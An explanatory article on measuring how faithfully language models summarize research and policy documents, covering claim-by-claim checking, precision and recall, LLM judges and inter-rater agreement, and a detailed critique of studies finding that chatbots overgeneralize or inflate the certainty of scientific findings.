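# How reliably language models summarize science and policy, and how to test them

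## What a faithful summary is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people routinely ask them to summarize long documents such as research papers, clinical trials, draft laws and thousands of responses to a public consultation. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 81 percent of 816 academic authors had used such tools somewhere in their work. Medicine has a use for them too. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical studies, lists more than 400,000 trials, and *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) points out that a single finished trial may need separate summaries for doctors, patients and the insurers who decide what to pay for.

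Someone who reads a summary instead of its source (the document or set of documents it summarizes) saves time but can't catch errors by comparing the two. In a reliability test, people or programs compare a batch of summaries with their sources and count the errors, using definitions set beforehand. Choosing what to count takes care because a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence.

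### One study, badly summarized

In an invented study, two hospitals ran a six-month trial of a balance-exercise program with 412 adults over 65. Half did the exercises and half received ordinary care. The exercise group had 110 accidents, mostly slips and falls, and the other group had 125, a reduction of 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 32 percent fewer accidents to 14 percent more. Nine people in each group broke a bone, so the trial found no effect on fractures.

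A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. If researchers repeated the same study many times and calculated a range each time, 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true value. A wider range means a less precise estimate. This one extends past zero, so the trial cannot rule out that the program has no effect or does a little harm.

Now a summary of that study, in the kind of prose that a language model produces without difficulty:

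> Balance training prevents accidents in older people. In a six-month trial with 412 participants, the program cut accidents by 21 percent. Hospitals should offer it to all older patients.

It reads well, and it has six faults.

| In the summary | In the study | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "older people" | adults over 65 in two hospitals | widened population |
| "prevents" | fewer accidents during one six-month trial | past tense turned into present |
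| "cut accidents", with no range | anything from 32 percent fewer to 14 percent more | lost uncertainty |
| "21 percent" | 12 percent | wrong number |
| no mention of fractures | nine people with fractures in each group | omitted null result |
| "Hospitals should offer it" | no recommendation | added recommendation |

The change of tense turns a report of what happened to these patients in those six months ("prevented") into a general rule about balance training ("prevents"). Together with the wider population, it produces an overgeneralization, a conclusion broader than the source's own, which some tests count as a separate error. The omitted null result (a finding of no effect) is the hardest of the six to catch, because a grader who reads only the summary has no sentence to object to.

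Williams graded summaries of real trials on six dimensions, scoring each from 1 (a clear violation, such as a fabricated result) to 3 (full faithfulness). On that scale, the missing interval would count against "statistical integrity" and the recommendation against "unsupported claims". The missing fractures would count against "outcome coverage" and probably also "selective reporting", since the summary kept the favorable result and dropped the disappointing one. Because one fault can lower two scores, adding up the scores would not give a count of errors.

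Software detects some of these faults better than others. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that automatic checkers catch coarse errors, such as a swapped name or a dropped "not". Shifted quantities (such as the 21 that should be a 12), reversed causes and events in the wrong order are still hard to detect reliably.

### Supported, true and well written

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it and each claim is stated as strongly as in the source. It is factually accurate if its claims are true, whether or not the source supports them. The two usually go together, but a summary can have one without the other.

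Suppose the summary of the exercise trial also contained the sentence "Falls are a common cause of hip fractures in old age." That is true, but nothing in the invented study bears on it, so it is an unsupported claim. Now suppose the study's introduction wrongly states that adult bone stops renewing itself at thirty. A summary that attributed this claim to the study would report the source faithfully but pass on a falsehood, since bone renews itself throughout life. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summaries, counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if the source passage states that water has a smell, even though the claim is true. Some researchers use "hallucination" for false statements and others for unsupported ones, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

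For summaries of research and policy documents, the strict standard, which counts even a true addition as an error, is safer. Readers take each sentence of a summary as a report of the source, and people cite the source on the strength of the summary. When the true sentence about hip fractures appears next to the trial's results, it looks like something the trial found. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued for a looser standard in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They would allow true additions because background knowledge can improve a summary, as it improves a good sports report, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Their own data suggested that allowing additions was risky. Trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC news articles and found that more than 90 percent of the material the systems had added from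 outside the article was wrong. That figure no longer describes current tools, because today's language models know far more than those systems did.

Fluent writing is not evidence of either property. One of the articles that Maynez and colleagues used reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system summarized it in a fluent sentence about "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but Khan was Goldsmith's likely main rival and had never been mayor. Graders usually score fluency without the source. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), for example, omits the source text from its instructions for scoring fluency from 1 to 5, because fluency depends on the summary alone. A high fluency score therefore gives no information about whether the summary matches the source.

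A text can also be more faithful than fluent. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn small sets of data into sentences in several languages. In Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, the large models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness and 3.53 for fluency, a gap of 1.32 points, compared with 0.54 in English. Another language model gave those scores, and the texts were not summaries, but the results fit the expected pattern of clumsy sentences with the right facts.

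Readers find it hard to judge a text's substance separately from its style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a 2023 experiment, compared the errors that paid online workers reported with those the researchers themselves found in the same texts. The workers caught fewer factual errors when the writing was more assertive. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how faithful health summaries appeared to 50 lay readers separately from how the summaries fared in a check against the original abstracts. Readers rated summaries tailored to their questions above expert-written ones, but some of the tailoring methods could introduce unsupported material, a risk that a satisfaction survey would not have detected.

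### Checking one claim at a time

The simplest test would be to give a grader the source and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful, but people grade too leniently. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence is enough to fail a summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined whether human graders apply that rule. They took four datasets in which people had passed or failed whole summaries, and had five language models score each sentence separately. On two of the datasets, the human verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

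They then pulled out summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged some sentence in them. A manual review found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right.

Claim-by-claim checking removes the temptation, because the grader never gives a verdict on the whole. It goes like this:

1. Split the summary into claims, each a short statement with one piece of information. The second sentence of the faulty summary becomes four: the trial lasted six months; it had 412 participants; the program reduced accidents; the reduction was 21 percent.
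2. For each claim, look for the passage in the source that bears on it.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not supported. A claim counts as contradicted when the source conflicts with it, and as not supported when the source is silent or too weak to carry it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The other two sentences of the faulty summary add one claim each, bringing the total to six. The source supports the six months and the 412 participants but contradicts the 21 percent. The general statement about older people goes beyond the source, and the recommendation is not in it.

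The remaining claim is "the program reduced accidents". A lenient grader will accept it because the exercise group had fewer accidents, making the score 3 out of 6. A strict grader will reject it because the interval includes the possibility of no reduction, making the score 2 out of 6. Whoever runs the test therefore has to write down, before grading starts, whether a claim must match its source in strength as well as in content.

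This form of the recipe goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which used it to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. The researchers scored individual facts rather than whole sentences because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They acknowledged that the score weights every fact equally, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death. They also acknowledged that the method works only when the source does not contradict itself and its support for each fact is beyond dispute, which rules out nuanced or debatable claims. Much science and policy writing does not meet these conditions. A conclusion drawn from several partly conflicting papers seldom fits a yes-or-no label, so tests of such conclusions tend to grade the degree of support instead.

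The score also doesn't measure what the text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but mentions her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it and became queen.

### Precision, recall and F1

The missing fractures in the exercise trial are the same kind of gap. To detect it, a test needs a second list, made independently of the summary, of the facts a reader should get. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) sets out the resulting measures in a form that suits summaries well, although its experiments were on answers to open questions.

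Precision is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Recall is the share of the key facts that the summary covers. Suppose a second, more careful summary of the exercise trial makes 8 claims, 7 of which the source supports, and covers 5 of the 10 key facts that two experts have listed. Its precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and its recall is 5/10, or 50%.

Precision = 7 / 8 = 0.875

Recall = 5 / 10 = 0.5

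F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does:

F1 = 2 × 0.875 × 0.5 / (0.875 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

The ordinary average would be 0.69. The difference grows as precision and recall move apart, and a summary with perfect precision and zero recall gets an F1 of zero.

This summary would pass a check that looks only for unsupported claims and has a pass mark of, say, 85 percent. Tightening the check would not help, because if an editor deleted the one unsupported claim, precision would rise to 7 out of 7 but half of what the reader needed would still be missing. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to write almost nothing. For example, the summary "The trial had 412 participants" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1.

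Measuring recall alone creates the opposite problem, because a model can raise its score by writing at length and including more of the key facts by chance. Jafari and colleagues observed something close to this among six small or older models on 200 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, and had the highest recall of the six (44.4 percent) but the lowest precision (28.6 percent). GPT-4o mini wrote about five claims per fact and had the highest precision (38.6 percent), while its recall (42.6 percent) was only 1.8 points lower than Flash-Lite's.

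Plain recall counts every key fact equally. Jafari and colleagues also have a weighted version, which gives each fact an importance score between 0 and 1 and measures the share of the total importance that the summary covers. If the five facts that the careful summary covers are background details worth 0.5 each, and the five it misses (including the interval and the fractures) are worth 1 each, weighted recall is 2.5 out of 7.5, or 0.33. Weighting facts and counting them equally both involve judgment, but equal counting is a poor choice for a reader who has to decide whether to fund the program.

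The list of key facts often comes from a reference summary, which a person has written and the test uses as its standard of comparison. *TracSum* (2025), a test for summaries of medical texts, splits each reference summary into single claims and counts how many of them the model's summary also expresses. The score therefore depends on the person who wrote the reference. Journalists wrote the reference summaries in the BBC data as opening lines for their own articles, and Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9 percent of them contained material the article did not support. A model that kept strictly to the article would have lost marks for leaving that material out.

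An older method, which takes less work, measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with the reference, without checking individual claims. This overlap is a weak guide to faithfulness. In the BBC data, its correlation with human verdicts on faithfulness was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An automatic test of whether the article implies the summary reached 0.43. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports that overlap scores match human judgments of quality even less well when a large language model has written the summary, partly because such models select and arrange information in their own way.

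### The graders

Splitting and labeling claims by hand is slow, so many tests give part of the job to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the claim, the source and written criteria, and returns a label or a score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reviews research reporting that capable judges make large-scale grading possible but have systematic biases. Researchers have to measure how often LLM judges make errors, and do the same for human graders.

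Human graders' beliefs about who wrote a text can influence their ratings. Akpinar and colleagues showed 69 readers, most of whom held or were pursuing a doctorate, abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions. One was the original, one was written by the model Llama 3.1 8B from the full paper, and one was the original edited by the same model. The readers were confident that they could recognize the model's involvement, but they could not do so reliably. Their beliefs about its involvement still affected how clear, comprehensive and credible they found the text, and they preferred writing they thought was human.

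This prejudice is the reason for blind evaluation, in which graders do not know who or what wrote each text. Akpinar and colleagues' result suggests that graders will guess anyway, but as long as they guess poorly, the prejudice should affect human and machine texts alike and not bias the comparison. In another form of blinding, graders record their own answer before they see the model's, so that they cannot simply agree with it. To measure how often their five judge models were wrong, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts or the datasets' existing labels.

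If two graders label the same claims, the obvious check is how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa is a figure for agreement that takes the luck out. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a case in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of babies' heart rates into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 0.85. One of them calls 30 percent of the recordings abnormal and the other 45 percent. If both had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, which makes 0.52 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

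κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare, as they are in most decent summaries. Suppose two graders check 100 claims and each flags 5 as unsupported, but their lists share only one claim. They agree on that claim and on the 91 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 92 percent. Chance alone would give 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. The graders agree that most claims are fine but seldom agree on which ones are unsupported. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking at agreement on the rare category separately, which here means dividing the one shared flag by the average of 5 flags per grader to get 0.2.

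Test scores need confidence intervals as much as trial results do, because the summaries and the graders are both samples. If 7 of 8 claims are supported, precision is 0.875 with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.53 to 0.98, so the summarizer could be very good or could get nearly half its claims wrong. With 700 of 800 supported, the interval narrows to about 0.85 to 0.90. Even that interval is too narrow if the 800 claims come from only a few dozen summaries, because claims in the same summary tend to go wrong together. A single misread table, for example, can make five of them wrong.

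## Research findings made broader than the study

The faulty summary of the exercise trial turned the trial's result into a general rule about older people. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often chatbots overgeneralize in this way. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research and found that several widely used models regularly broadened the conclusions.

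Their sources came from eight leading journals. Four were general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), and four publish research from many fields, including *Nature* and *Science*. Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent abstracts (the short summaries researchers put at the top of their own papers) from each journal, counting back from December 2023. The chatbots produced 4,300 of the summaries from these 200 abstracts and the other 600 from 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. Specialists had already summarized each of those articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians, so the chatbots' summaries could be compared with human ones.

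Peters and Chin-Yee chose the first four models in January 2024. These were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Of the abstracts, the six newer models summarized only the medical ones. Three of the ten models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) also summarized full articles.

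### Three signs of a broader claim

Whether a claim is too broad is a matter of judgment, so Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features of wording instead.

A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, so "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. One abstract in the test concerned patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Blood clots within 90 days were more common among patients given aspirin than among those given enoxaparin, another drug against clotting. LLaMA 3.3's summary left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis, and stated that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations.

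The second marker is the present tense, as in the change from "prevented" to "prevents" in the exercise trial. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

An action-guiding claim turns a source's description into a recommendation. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already have heart disease. According to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients. This is a mild case because the abstract's wording was already close to a recommendation.

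A text counted as "generalized" if it had at least one of these markers and "restricted" if it had none. The markers overlap, because a generic is in the present tense by definition. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense for every model and prompt. Verb tense therefore seems to have determined the label. Shifts toward recommendations never exceeded 5 percent of those models' summaries.

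Two experts labeled every text using criteria they had registered in advance. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, relabeled 100 of them, and agreement was good (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95). Peters and Chin-Yee don't mention blinding the two main coders, but tense is easy to check, so this is less of a concern than it would be for labels that required subtler judgment.

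The researchers then counted the broadening in two ways. They define overall overgeneralization as the number of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the number of abstracts with them. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, so the overall figure was 45. Specific overgeneralization is the number of restricted abstracts whose own summaries were generalized. ChatGPT-4o had 48 of these. The overall figure is lower by three because three other summaries went from generalized to restricted.

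Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out in the overall figure. Claude 2 broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so its totals look almost perfect even though it changed the scope in 23 summaries. Estimating how often a single summary will mislead requires the specific count.

### Results by model

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy on other tasks in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table gives the percentage of the 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that had generalized conclusions. Blank cells are combinations with no reported test.

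| Text | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 (no prompt) | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

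LLaMA 3.3 did worst and the Claude models did best. Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts and that none of the Claude models did. But only one percentage point separated ChatGPT-4.5, which they counted as significantly different at 41 percent, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 40 percent. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none) was 0.047. In their methods section, they set a stricter limit of 0.025 for this analysis, and under that limit only five of the ten models differed significantly.

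They also concluded that newer models tended to do worse. This mostly holds within each company's line of models. With the simple prompt, the LLaMA share rose from 51 to 89 percent, the Claude share rose from 19 to 31 to 40, and the GPT share rose from 34 to 50 to 65 before falling to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. The pattern is less consistent across companies, since DeepSeek did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo on that prompt.

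Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models broaden findings because companies tune chatbots on human ratings. If raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones, models will learn to give them. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview at the time, so its lower share of broadened summaries would fit a tendency that grows with tuning. But one preview model is weak evidence for that, and they didn't test the explanation directly.

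The type of journal mattered a great deal. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. Top medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, which a model can broaden by switching to the present. By this method of counting, an abstract already in the present tense can hardly be broadened further. Across all 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt produced 33 more generalized summaries than there were generalized abstracts, and 30 of those came from the medical half. The headline results are therefore mostly about clinical research, and they can't be applied to fields such as economics or ecology without a new test.

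### Why "five times more likely" is wrong

For the full-length articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The study's abstract described this as "nearly five times more likely", and Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, repeated the figure, although an odds ratio is different from a ratio of probabilities.

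The probability of an event is the share of cases in which it happens. The odds are that share divided by the share of cases in which it does not happen. At 20 percent the two are close, because the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. At 65 percent the odds are 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. ChatGPT-4o's summaries and the medical abstracts therefore compare as follows:

Risk ratio = 0.65 / 0.20 = 3.25

Odds ratio = (0.65 / 0.35) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 7.4

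The correct description of these numbers is "more than three times as likely", not "seven times as likely". The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities widens as the event becomes more common. For LLaMA 3.3, Peters and Chin-Yee report an adjusted odds ratio of 39 against the abstracts and describe it as a likelihood 39 times higher, which is impossible. If 20 percent of the abstracts have generalized conclusions, a model that generalized every time would be only five times as likely to do so.

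How much more likely the models were to generalize conclusions, given an odds ratio of 4.85, depends on how often the specialists did so. If 10 percent of the specialists' summaries had generalized conclusions, 35 percent of the models' summaries would, making the models three and a half times as likely to generalize. If the specialists' figure were 50 percent, the models' would be 83 percent, which is less than twice as likely. The gap between chatbots and specialists is real in either case, but smaller than the popular version suggests.

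The figure also averages over very different models. Compared with the same specialists' summaries, the odds ratio was about 2.1 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Three runs of ChatGPT-4 gave 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5. Four of the six batches of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo in some form, and a different mix of models would have produced a different average.

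### Asking for accuracy and turning down the randomness

In this study, telling models to avoid errors, the first remedy most people would try, raised the share of generalized summaries for five of the six models that received the prompt. DeepSeek's share nearly doubled, from 46 to 87 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24 percent. Across models, the odds of a generalized summary rose by a factor of 1.90, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

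Peters and Chin-Yee compare this effect to "ironic rebound" in people, who find it harder not to think of a pink elephant after being told not to. They stress that the comparison is untested and that models are not people. Ironic rebound also wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's share rose from 46 to 68 percent with the step-by-step prompt.

Length is another possible explanation. One broad sentence is enough to label a whole summary as too broad, so longer summaries are more likely to get the label. If asking a model to be careful makes it write more, the share of summaries labeled too broad will rise even if each sentence is no worse than before. The regressions adjusted for temperature and repeat testing, but not for summary length. Scoring each claim separately could settle whether length explains the result.

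Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. At 0 the model picks the most likely next word, and higher values let it pick less likely ones. Programmers can change the setting, but users of an ordinary chat window usually can't. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. Because this figure refers to odds, the share of summaries that generalize would fall by less than 76 percent. A model that generalized in 50 percent of its summaries at 0.7 would drop to about 19 percent, and one that started at 80 percent would drop to about 49.

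### Is a broader sentence an error?

Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the source's own wording and did not judge whether any of the broader claims were justified. Two of their examples show how wide a range of departures this count includes.

One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison. Another abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the null result, and it adds "safe",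 although the conclusion it summarized concerned only effectiveness. Both summaries count as overgeneralizations, but a doctor could act badly on the second, while it's hard to see who would be harmed by the first.

The blogger Matt Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that "what counts as a mistake depends on what you think summaries are for". Abstracts are compressed and deliberately cautious, but in discussion sections researchers routinely speculate about causes and connect their results to wider theories, and nobody calls that an error. Readers want a summary to help them understand research, Grawitch argues, so some broadening is part of a summary's purpose. On this view, the study measured how closely the summaries matched the text and left open whether the models distorted the evidence.

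Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge in their paper that science depends on generalizing from samples, and that members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them. They argue that whether a broader claim is acceptable depends on the request. If a user asks only for a summary of a given text, any change in scope is a fault, because the original researchers may have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence.

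That answer is convincing for the use they describe. An analyst who summarizes a trial for a minister needs to know what the trial's authors were willing to claim, and can then add an interpretation under the analyst's own name. The answer is less convincing as a defense of how others presented the study. According to Utrecht University's press release, models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. That figure comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt, and nobody checked whether those conclusions were inaccurate.

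Grawitch also objects to the comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch*, whose contributors are specialists writing for other clinicians. They know their audience and have good reason to be careful, whereas the prompt assigned the chatbots no such role. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that university press officers or marketing staff, who have an incentive to hype, might do worse than these specialists. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so the comparison shows that a short summary can keep to the scope of its source, but not that chatbots are worse than people in general.

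Grawitch's argument that abstracts are an unfairly cautious standard doesn't apply to the 100 full-length articles, because the researchers also compared the models' summaries of these with the articles themselves. The odds ratio in that comparison was 6.72, higher than in the comparison with the specialists' summaries.

### How cautious abstracts really are

Researchers may state their main result more cautiously in a paper's discussion than in its abstract. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, had a language model (OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B) read about 14,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The model identified each article's main result and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.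 The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the eight journals, which covered fields such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics. In the humanities and social science journals, the scores were similar across sections.

This means that even a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate the paper. The risk is greatest when a model can't access the full text, which is common because many papers are behind paywalls. Medical abstracts that put a favorable spin on a disappointing trial are a more serious version of the same problem. Grawitch's point about discussion sections still holds, since authors can hedge their main result there while speculating freely about what it might mean. However, Thelwall did not test any summaries, and he relied on a single model's reading of articles from a single publisher. He did not compare the model with human readers, arguing that how a model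 interprets the text is what matters here.

Abstracts may be becoming less cautious too. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared machine-learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using a collection of 44,946 papers, and found that hedging language fell by 23 percent. They suggest that writing with language models makes scientific prose more confident. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that, and Thelwall cites an earlier count in the journal *Science* that found hedging words already in decline between 1997 and 2021. Whatever the cause, if a paper omits a "may" that its evidence requires, a summary that also omits it will count as faithful in any test that uses the paper's wording as the standard.

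### What readers make of the wording

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers respond to the difference between "reduced" and "reduces". The participants were 192 laypeople, with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Each rated 18 one-sentence conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Every conclusion was written as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"), and participants were randomly assigned the version they saw.

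In one question, participants rated how widely the finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across all groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. So the wording modestly changes what readers conclude. Past-tense claims also seemed slightly more credible than generics, so careful writing need not sound weak.

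Psychologists read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by about a third of a point, and biomedical researchers did so by about half a point. A scientist may therefore write a generic without realizing how broadly the public will take it. Psychologists also lowered their ratings for past-tense claims by about half a point more than laypeople did, while laypeople still treated such claims as nearly as general as generics. This weakens an earlier recommendation by Peters and Chin-Yee that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense. Doing so would make summaries more faithful, but many lay readers would still overgeneralize from them.

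The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate runs for each. Both models rated the conclusions as more widely applicable than the laypeople did, and as much more credible (by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5). When the researchers asked for the best way to report a statistically significant finding of medium size, 64 percent of the people who made a choice picked "this study suggests" and 6 percent picked the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52 percent of its runs, sometimes explaining that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 picked it in 4 percent.

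Peters and colleagues think this may help explain why generics are so common in model-written summaries. The link is plausible, but they collected ratings, not summaries, and how a model answers a survey question may not match how it summarizes a paper. The readers also saw each conclusion without the surrounding details that might have limited it.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-marker test at a similar scale on models released since March 2025. The percentages in the table therefore describe chatbots that newer versions have replaced, and they should not be used as estimates for current ones. Grawitch ran the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overgeneralizations did not reliably appear, though he notes that this is an anecdote about one article.

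*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update, though it measures something slightly different, which is whether models keep a text's level of certainty when they reword it. Changing "may cause" to "causes" changes the certainty even if the tense and the population stay the same. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, acted as judge and compared each original with its rewrite twice, once in each order, with neither labeled. On 240 pairs that people also rated, the judge matched the human consensus better than the average individual did. But those people agreed only weakly with one another, so small differences between models should not carry much weight.

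Recent models still have this problem. When the researchers asked models to rewrite scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 percent. Human journalists changed it in 24 percent of their news stories about the same findings, although they worked under different conditions. Gemini made the claim more certain in 50 percent of all its rewrites, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 15 percent and weakened it in about twice as many.

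Newspaper style tends to be confident, so those figures are probably higher than ordinary summaries would produce. Belem and colleagues also had five smaller or older models summarize or paraphrase whole academic abstracts, then matched the claims in the output to those in the original. Certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most skewed toward increases, making 21 percent of the claims more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarizing science, but that advice does not hold on this measure. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated the whole-document measure against human readers, and they treat these results as preliminary.

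Two more pieces of the 2025 advice look doubtful. Peters and Chin-Yee warned that asking for accuracy could backfire, but Belem and colleagues found that explicit instructions helped. Telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's level of certainty cut the share of altered news rewrites from 64 to 42 percent, averaged over five models. With the instruction about certainty, increases and decreases in certainty were also roughly balanced, but about 40 percent of the rewrites still changed it. Temperature 0, which had reduced overgeneralization in 2025, increased the distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by making claims more confident.

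The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. But a prompt or setting that worked in one study may have no effect, or make the results worse, with another model. Anyone who relies on one needs to test it on the model and type of document they are using.

Repeated rewriting is another risk, since a press officer may condense a paper with one chatbot and a reader may condense the press release with another. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change to scientific findings happened in the first round, but changes to sentences from radiology reports kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40 percent after five.

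## Clinical trial results rewritten for patients and clinicians

Doctors reading about a clinical trial look for the size of the effect and the dosing, insurers want to know how the treatment compares with others, and patients need the result in ordinary words. European Union law requires trial sponsors to provide a plain-language summary of the results. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that medical writers spend more than 165 minutes on each summary.

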